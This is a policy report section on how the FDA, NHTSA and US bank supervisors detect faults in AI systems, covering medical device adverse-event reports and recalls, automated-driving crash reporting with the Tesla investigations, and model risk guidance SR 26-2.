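General incident forms leave out much of what a specialist needs to know, so a form written for one field might work better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a form for medical devices, its own codes for device faults, and the power to act against manufacturers. Its system is a good test of whether a sector regulator's existing records can reveal faults in AI.

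### Who has to report, and when

The FDA's current rule on device reports dates from 1995, when most devices were hardware such as stents and hip implants. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
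| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

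Hospitals may report malfunctions but don't have to. Doctors' offices don't count as facilities under the rule. A hospital must report a death if it suspects that its sepsis software contributed to it, but it has no duty to tell anyone if its doctors merely notice that the software has started to miss more patients. The rule also covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and some clinical software doesn't.

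A reporter needs only a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed to the harm. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the 30-day reporting period starts when any employee of the manufacturer learns of the event. For urgent cases, the guidance also counts what managers learn from trend analysis. This lets the rule cover some problems that show up only across many patients, but none of the duties in the table requires anyone to measure a device's accuracy after sale.

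The FDA has published the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. In March 2026 it launched a single platform for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE that May. The new system publishes reports in near real time instead of quarterly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the reporting duties stay the same, so the change should make reports easier to search without adding new kinds of reports.

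### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well reports in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, capture problems with AI devices. It matches the FDA's list of AI devices to MAUDE records, yielding 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

They found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports for AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type implies a lower figure, since the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. By either count, most AI devices have few reports or none.

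Two products dominate the reports. One identifies microbes in patient samples, and most of its 319 reports describe a wrong identification. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and most of its 275 reports describe wrong readings. These products may have more users than others, or their manufacturers may report problems more diligently. MAUDE has no data on how much each product is used, so the counts don't show that these two are worse than other products.

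Manufacturers and other reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. They classed only two reports as deaths. Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither family indicated that the device was involved.

Basic facts were often missing, and more often than for other devices:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
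| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Based on the paper's counts, the second figure for AI devices is closer to 65%, still well above 43%. Some of these gaps are hard to close. In one case, the glucose monitor's manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to help find the fault.

The missing locations matter especially for AI because a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals. If ten reports came from the same hospital, an analyst might suspect that its patients or data contributed to the problem, but without locations the reports look unrelated.

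The number of reports is also a poor guide to a device's danger. Some of the malfunctions reported for the glucose monitor were user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system that sends patients' alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. MAUDE can record failures like these because a missing alarm is a definite event that staff can notice.

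### Why a badly calibrated model produces no report

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Nobody can tell from this case alone whether the device is faulty, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease.

Babic and colleagues then imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If the 80% figure were right, about 80 patients would be ill, and the number would nearly always fall between 70 and 90. With only 30 ill, the device is clearly miscalibrated. But the chart of any one of the 70 healthy patients wouldn't show this, because an accurate 80% risk would still leave about one patient in five healthy.

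For this fault to reach the FDA, several things would have to happen in turn:

1. Someone would have to collect the scores and diagnoses of many patients and compare them. The hospital has the diagnoses, but has no duty to make the comparison.
2. The hospital would have to tell the manufacturer or the FDA, although it doesn't have to report malfunctions.
3. The manufacturer would have to decide that the result is a malfunction. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A* covers failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the device's labelling. If the label makes no claim about calibration, the device may not have failed to meet anything.
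4. The manufacturer would have to conclude that the fault is likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs. Overstated risks may mostly lead to unnecessary tests.
5. Someone would have to describe a pattern among 100 patients on a form designed for one event.

Babic and colleagues conclude that the system has no means of reporting such problems, but the definition of a malfunction may allow some of them to be reported. If the manufacturer claimed on the label that the software catches 80% of cases and a hospital showed that it catches 50%, the manufacturer would have a hard time arguing that the device met its specifications. This requires a specific claim and somebody to check it.

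Drift is harder to fit into the definition, because the device may not have changed. Babic and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men and then used by older men who aren't obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the measurements that go with it differ, so accuracy may fall. In concept drift, the link between the measurements and the disease changes, as might happen if a tool tested on general hospital patients were used to manage the queue for intensive care. Nothing has broken in either case, and the device may still perform as its label describes on patients like those in the original study.

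A claim about average accuracy can also hide unequal performance. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a larger ethnic group and 100 from a smaller one. The software misses 90 patients in the larger group and 30 in the smaller. Overall it catches 88% of cases, which meets a labelled claim of 85%, but it catches only 70% in the smaller group. Each of those 30 missed patients might have a report if they suffered serious harm, but the reports would not show that the software missed cases in their group at three times the rate of the larger group.

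Some problems are never reported, even as individual complaints. If a triage tool is useless, doctors may ignore it, and few would think to report that as a malfunction.

### What recalls reveal

A recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, is another sign of problems after sale. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation.

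Recalls were more common among devices without a known clinical performance study, which tests a device's safety and effectiveness in a clinical setting:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other device features. At any given time, a device with missing information was an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as one with a study. The true figure probably lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval), so there may be no difference.

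They also found more recalls among devices with reported usage problems, meaning that people used them in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected. Companies had recalled 12 of these 31 devices. The estimated ratio was 3.33, again with an interval that just includes 1, or no effect (0.97 to 10.71). Both findings are plausible, but 43 recalls are too few to establish them.

The clearest result was that companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of software-only devices, a statistically significant difference. Some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI, because a scanner can also be recalled for a faulty cable or a loose part.

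Ren and colleagues matched the devices to MAUDE and to safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching MAUDE report, and 22 had no match in either source. They matched by device and manufacturer name, so they probably missed some reports. Even so, the result suggests that companies often learned of faults in some other way. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem, so the 860 devices without a recall aren't necessarily accurate.

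Better evidence before devices are sold would help, but it is scarce. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026), researchers found that only three of more than 1,300 AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes.

### Harm that passes through staff and workflow

Testing a model more thoroughly would still leave out what people do with its output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the path from a fault to an injury into five stages. Applied to sepsis software, the path might look like this:

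1. A hospital laboratory changes how it measures a blood value.
2. The software gives a sick patient a low score.
3. A busy nurse trusts the score and doesn't check the patient again.
4. Doctors start antibiotics hours late.
5. The patient gets worse and needs intensive care.

Staff could stop the harm at several of these stages. A different nurse might have ignored the score, and then the same software error would have hurt nobody. Correct outputs can also lead to harm. An accurate screening tool may refer more patients than a clinic can see, so urgent cases wait longer.

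Sebin and Karaman Sebin collect evidence for the different stages, including a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians images that explained the advice didn't significantly reduce the loss.

In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers looked at the advice a large language model gave in 1,469 patient visits. They judged it actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the system. Injury records alone would therefore have missed the harmful advice, which overstates the danger if it is counted without patient outcomes.

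Device reports mostly cover the last stage. Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers don't have to report an event caused solely by user error if nobody died or was seriously injured, although they should keep a record of it. When someone is injured, the report may place the error at the wrong stage. In one case that Babic and colleagues describe, heart analysis software gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation found that an analyst had made the mistake. Anyone counting injuries in MAUDE would have counted this one against the device.

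### A specialised form with the same blind spot

The FDA's form is specialised in devices, but it wasn't designed for AI. It has far more detail than the OECD's form, yet both are built around an event that somebody has noticed. The five questions show how far the current system is from one that would reveal a drifting model:

| | Current device report | Record that would show drift |
|---|---|---|
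| Unit of observation | One event | All patients scored in a month |
| Trigger | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Accuracy below a set limit |
| Fields | Event, device, outcome for the patient, type of problem | Scores, diagnoses, patient groups, model version |
| Pass mark | Manufacturer's specifications and label claims | Minimum accuracy for that use |
| Recipient | FDA, manufacturer or both | FDA, manufacturer and hospital |

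The FDA, which receives the reports, needs the least change. It already has authority over manufacturers, which a new AI oversight body would have to acquire, and it employs people who understand medicine. Their expertise is valuable, but it doesn't help much until someone collects a different kind of record.

### Quarterly reports, labels and hospital monitoring

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA each quarter about any significant update to the training data or substantial change in how hospitals use the device. They suggest that manufacturers also check whether similar patients get similar results, and that regulators request results for different demographic groups. The FDA would propose the metrics in draft guidance and invite comments from industry.

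This would make reports due on a schedule rather than after an injury, which suits problems that develop gradually. It would also be a fairly small administrative change, since the FDA has let some manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries since 2018, and 552 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were eligible. But those summaries still consist of individual malfunctions, so the content of the reports would have to change as well as the timing.

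The main weakness is that a manufacturer can report only what it knows. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may change without the manufacturer finding out. The manufacturer would usually need data from hospitals to learn of the change.

Another proposal is to give devices labels similar to the nutrition labels on food. A label could describe the people on whom the manufacturer tested the device. If they were all White men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a hospital in California would have reason to doubt the results for young Black women. Clearer instructions might also reduce user errors. Labels can warn users about the possibility of drift, but they can't show when it has happened.

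Labels could also make the existing reporting rule more effective. A device that fails to meet a claim on its label counts as malfunctioning, so if labels gave accuracy for each ethnic group, a shortfall in one group would be easier to treat as reportable. But manufacturers would then have a reason to claim as little as possible, unless the FDA decided which figures a label must contain.

Monitoring in hospitals would address the lack of data most directly. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, said the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or names. ECRI has also expanded its own network for reporting device problems to cover AI.

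ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a system off. Otherwise, a hospital may detect a decline and then spend weeks arguing about who decides. Schabacker doubts that requiring clinicians to review the output gives much protection unless the hospital checks how often they catch serious errors.

Monitoring costs money, and tests of the *AEGIS* drift score showed that a small hospital may have too few patients to detect a change. Pooling data from many hospitals would help, which is a good reason for a national programme.

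Hospitals and doctors also disagree with companies about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have told the FDA that the makers of these devices should answer for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument seems reasonable for testing the model, but the makers would still need each hospital's diagnoses. A workable rule would probably make the developer responsible for the analysis and the hospital responsible for supplying the data.

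### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that finds drift may want to retrain its model, but US device law normally requires a new FDA review for a significant change. The law has offered an alternative, called a predetermined change control plan, since December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

In its plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on data from more hospitals, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes still go through the usual process.

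For example, a plan for sepsis software might allow a new version only if it catches at least 65% of cases on a fixed set of patients and doesn't raise more false alarms than the old one. This gives the FDA a say in the pass mark before anyone retrains the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, an organisation can choose its pass mark alone.

Many devices could use such plans. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates. They add that update records are incompletely linked to records of later adverse events, so it can be hard to tell whether a new version caused a problem.

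But a change control plan covers changes to the software. If a hospital's patients change and the manufacturer doesn't update the model, the plan may never apply. It would help with drift only if it also committed the manufacturer to measure accuracy in use and to act when accuracy fell below a limit. A manufacturer could make that commitment, and the monitoring data from hospitals would allow it to follow through.

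### FDA policy at the end of 2026

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that gives patients general information would rank low on both scales, while one that can order treatment would rank high. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports this approach but asks for refinements.

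*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is one of the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. A discussion paper doesn't bind manufacturers, and guidance usually explains existing duties without creating new ones. The FDA would probably have to amend the reporting rule to make manufacturers report a decline in accuracy that hasn't yet put anyone at risk of serious injury.

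## US crash reports for automated driving

Incident reporting should work better on the roads than in hospitals, because a car crash is an event to report and a medical model that drifts produces no single event. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance since 2021, under its Standing General Order. It can then investigate the companies and press for recalls.

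### Who has to report, and when

The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Automated driving, Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are automated, while Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" counts as driver assistance despite its name, because a driver must supervise it.

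The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. As of May 2026, it applied to 106 listed carmakers, equipment and software developers, and operators of automated vehicles. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

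A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. If a driver assistance system switches off on a sharp bend and the car hits a tree four seconds later, the system is off at impact, and without the 30-second rule the company could treat the crash as an ordinary accident. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its request to renew the reporting scheme, that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control.

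The type of system and the severity of the crash determine the deadline:

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | 5 days | No report |
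| Property damage over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |

Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month. The rules exclude most crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does little damage, because NHTSA found reports of them less useful.

The definition of a crash includes collisions that the automated vehicle allegedly contributed to without hitting anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes hard and someone alleges that this made the next car swerve into a cyclist, the company has to report it. The company has to report a crash whether or not any part malfunctioned, a distinction that does matter under ISO 26262.

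Reporting deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it kept company staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, most companies also contact the agency directly after a notable crash. Waymo did so after the Santa Monica collision.

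### What the form lets an investigator do

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the 137 data fields that NHTSA published before the June 2025 changes. The agency has since cut some of them, but the current form still covers these subjects:

| Field | Example entries | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Automation engaged | Automated driving, driver assistance | Tells whether a person was supposed to be watching the road |
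| Within operational design domain | Yes, no | Separates bad driving from use in the wrong conditions |
| Version of the automation | Company's own label | Allows a comparison before and after an update |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow or ice | Shows whether crashes cluster on slippery roads |
| Object struck | Pedestrian, cyclist, fire engine, tree | Points to trouble recognising one kind of object |
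| Movement before the crash | Stopped, turning left, changing lanes | Separates cars that hit something from cars that others hit |
| Source of notice | Vehicle data, complaint, police, media | Gives an idea of which crashes the company may miss |
| Data available | Video, crash recorder, police report | Tells NHTSA what evidence to request |

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is built for, such as mapped city streets below 45 miles an hour without snow. An investigator will want to know why the system was on if a car crashed outside its domain, and should look more closely at the driving if the crash happened inside it. Medical incident reports could similarly record whether the patient resembled the people on whom the manufacturer tested the software.

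The fields are most useful together. If 12 reports involve the same software version, a left turn and a cyclist, an investigator has a fairly specific fault to look for. On the OECD's general form, most of these details would have to go in the free-text description.

The form alone can't show what went wrong in a single crash. Even the longer version had no field for when the car detected a person or began to brake. NHTSA uses the form to pick out crashes that deserve a closer look, then asks the company for the missing details.

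### Crashes the company never hears about

Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash almost at once, because their vehicles carry many sensors and send data back. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some can't transmit much about a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

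A company that collects more data may therefore report more crashes than a company whose cars are more dangerous. Suppose two carmakers' fleets each drive 100 million miles with driver assistance on. The first fleet has 100 reportable crashes, and the company learns of 95 from data the cars send. The second fleet has 150, but its maker relies on complaints and learns of only 45. The second fleet looks about twice as safe, although it crashes 50% more often. Adjusting for miles driven wouldn't help, since both fleets drove the same distance.

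Ford, for example, was late to learn of two fatal crashes that involved its BlueCruise driver assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated both. According to comments to NHTSA from Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the Board's investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed those programmes to send crash data.

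Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA declined to change the definition of notice because it already covers information from any source, but that definition doesn't help when no information reaches the company. NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies didn't report, which probably catches many of the deaths but fewer of the minor injuries.

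Early reports can also be incomplete. A company may know within minutes that an air bag went off but not whether anyone was hurt. It must send an update if it learns something new about certain fields, such as injury severity, but it doesn't have to seek out that information. NHTSA also says that some companies classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, in earlier reports.

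### Counts without miles

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The older form included an odometer reading, but only for the car that crashed.

In this invented example, two robotaxi companies each report for a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 120 | 40 |
| Miles driven | 60 million | 8 million |
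| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A has three times as many crash reports as B, but B's cars crash two and a half times as often per mile.

That may still be the wrong ranking, because city streets have more junctions, cyclists and parked cars than highways, and A does most of its driving on highways:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 50 crashes in 50 million miles (1.0 per million) | 1 crash in 2 million miles (0.5) |
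| City | 70 crashes in 10 million miles (7.0) | 39 crashes in 6 million miles (6.5) |

Now B does better on both kinds of road, but the differences are small enough to be chance, and B's highway figure rests on a single crash. An analyst can fairly conclude that the two companies perform about equally in the city, but cannot yet compare them on highways. The analyst needs the miles driven on each kind of road to reach this conclusion, and the order does not require companies to report even their total miles.

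Crash report totals are a poor way to compare automated driving with driver assistance. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year for automated driving and 3,700 for driver assistance, even though driver assistance is already on millions of cars and Waymo has only a few thousand robotaxis. The totals differ partly because automated vehicles have stricter reporting rules and send back more data.

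Some who commented on the renewal wanted more context in the reports. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find a defect, because ten cars with the same software that drive into the same kind of barrier are worth investigating however far the fleet has travelled. It is weaker if the aim is to spot a gradual decline in safety. If reports about one company double in a year, NHTSA can't tell from the form whether the company's cars got worse or there were twice as many on the road. To find out, NHTSA would first have to decide that the increase was worth asking about.

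### How four crashes led to an investigation of Tesla

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. All four crashes in its opening notice came from General Order reports. The pattern would have been hard to find in NHTSA's older early-warning reports. Manufacturers file those quarterly, generally only after someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, and they don't identify which cars have driver assistance.

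By July 2026 the case had become an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. It covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek. Tesla's cameras had performed worse in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla removed the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and has relied on cameras since.

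On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August and daily fines for failing to respond. One request covered an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us", along with related emails, test records and data. NHTSA thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a system without radar. Other requests covered Tesla's marketing claims and a 2024 change that turned a reduced-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

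No general incident database could have forced Tesla to hand over such documents. But the specialised form was not enough by itself. The version in use in 2024 had a weather category for fog or smoke but none for glare or dust, so those details would have been recorded under "other" or in the written narrative. Someone had to read the reports and notice what they had in common. The analysis is still unfinished after more than 20 months, during which Tesla's customers have kept driving.

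Companies may claim that three fields of a crash report are confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA sees all three, but the public may not. Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets need some protection but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports.

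### Harm without a collision

The order only covers crashes that involve a physical impact. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes could cause a patient's death without touching anything, and its operator would have no crash to report. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that self-driving companies must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

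NHTSA decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the extra work. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, whereas nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a collision. The agency relies instead on complaints and the news, which can work well. In October 2025 it opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving, covering 2.88 million Teslas, over violations such as running red lights. 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a story from China's Xinhua news agency, lists 58 reports as the evidence, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the 58 therefore seem to describe violations that a driver noticed and reported even though there was no crash. A robotaxi passenger looking at a phone might not notice or report such a violation.

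### Renewal and planned rules

Under US law a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it collects information like this. NHTSA's previous three-year approval dated from March 2023. In March 2026 the agency invited comments on a renewal and received 14, most of them supportive. On 26 May it published its request for three more years, with the reporting rules unchanged. It rejected calls to drop driver assistance from the rules and turned down independent verification, which would have delayed the first reports.

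NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. That would give critics another chance to ask for data on mileage and near misses and for a stricter definition of notice. The agency also wants a single federal system to replace separate state reporting rules, so that companies don't have to describe the same crash in several formats.

NHTSA looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk, but there is no set crash rate above which an automated car counts as unsafe. A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would start to address this by seeking comment on objective, repeatable tests of automated driving and on metrics for tracking safety. Much of the groundwork is still research. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes work on simulation, on tests that mix real and virtual objects, and on independent trip recorders, which could one day supply some of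 the missing exposure data. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, has been drafting its own regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines checks before sale with in-service monitoring and reporting, in which the manufacturer tracks the system's performance on the road and reports it to the authorities. Earlier UN guidelines separate urgent reports on serious events from periodic reports on performance over time. Periodic reports could naturally include miles driven and problems that never cause a crash.

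The US has not joined the agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals based on UN regulations. American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale, so NHTSA depends more than European authorities do on what it learns once the cars are on the road.

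## US bank supervision and automated credit decisions

The FDA and NHTSA learn of most faults from reports that companies send after something has gone wrong. US bank supervisors can examine a bank whether or not anyone has complained. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) read banks' internal records and question their staff. By June 2026 they had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

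Examiners also have an established way to assess the software behind credit decisions. Banks call it model risk management, and it covers statistical methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

### How a bank checks its models

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the practice of model risk management in 2011, in guidance that bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together under stress. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but kept its main elements.

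A bank that uses a model to decide credit card applications lists it in an inventory, with enough information to understand the risks. An examiner can pick any model from that list, including one that has never caused trouble.

Before using the model, the bank normally validates it. Reviewers examine the design, assumptions and data, as well as the developers' tests, such as tests on applicants from a later year than those in the training data. The vendor of a purchased model may refuse to share its code, but the bank should still check how well the model performs.

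The bank then monitors the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default within a year, about 300 should default, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 35. If 450 default, the model is underestimating risk, and the bank should consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

Throughout, the model needs what the guidance calls "effective challenge" from people who understand it, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a fault but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

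A bank should find a decline in its credit model's accuracy through its own monitoring, and an examiner can ask for the figures even if the bank has not reported the decline. Hospitals have no comparable routine for sepsis software.

This kind of supervision has its own weaknesses. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds, as organizations do under ISO/IEC 42001, although an examiner can question them. Examination findings are also confidential, so researchers can't count failures across banks the way Babic and colleagues counted reports on medical devices. Banks also have a stronger motive to catch bad loans than wrongful refusals, because a default appears in their accounts as a loss, while the profit missed by refusing a good borrower doesn't appear at all.

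### What SR 26-2 changed

Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how closely to check a model based on its "materiality", which combines the model's purpose with how much business depends on it. If the bank considers a model immaterial, listing it and watching its performance may be enough. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank.

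This saves effort on models that hardly matter, but a model can matter much more to applicants than to the bank. A model for $500 emergency loans might handle 200,000 applications a year. Even if a bank with $50 billion in assets approved them all, it would lend $100 million, or 0.2% of its assets.

The definition of model risk has also narrowed, from the potential for adverse consequences in 2011 to the potential for "adverse financial consequences" now. An unfair credit refusal might still count if it led to a lawsuit, but the harm to the applicant is not part of the definition.

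The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business, but the agencies otherwise leave smaller banks to their own controls.

The guidance is also voluntary and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* also notes. SR 11-7 carried more weight in practice. American Banker notes that Congress's audit office concluded it was a rule, although it was labeled guidance.

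The OCC withdrew several other documents on the same day, including its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as large language models, or agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce answers. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. Other machine-learning models remain covered, so the guidance applies to a conventional credit score but not to a chatbot that reads bank statements and recommends refusals.

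American Banker's article accepts that the old rules, built for statistical models, suited language models poorly, and that applying them rigidly slowed careful projects. It objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Agents often pass work to each other. One might read an applicant's payslips, another summarise the finances and a third recommend a decision, so a misread salary could lead to a refusal. SR 26-2 covers risks from models that depend on each other, but not if the models are agents.

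Banks still have to control these systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the agencies' general expectations on risk management continue to apply. An examiner can therefore ask a bank how it tests its agents, but has less to compare the answer with.

In April the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

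The OCC was the first to issue guidance for its own examiners, publishing the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, because an executive order that autumn made this the government's term. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

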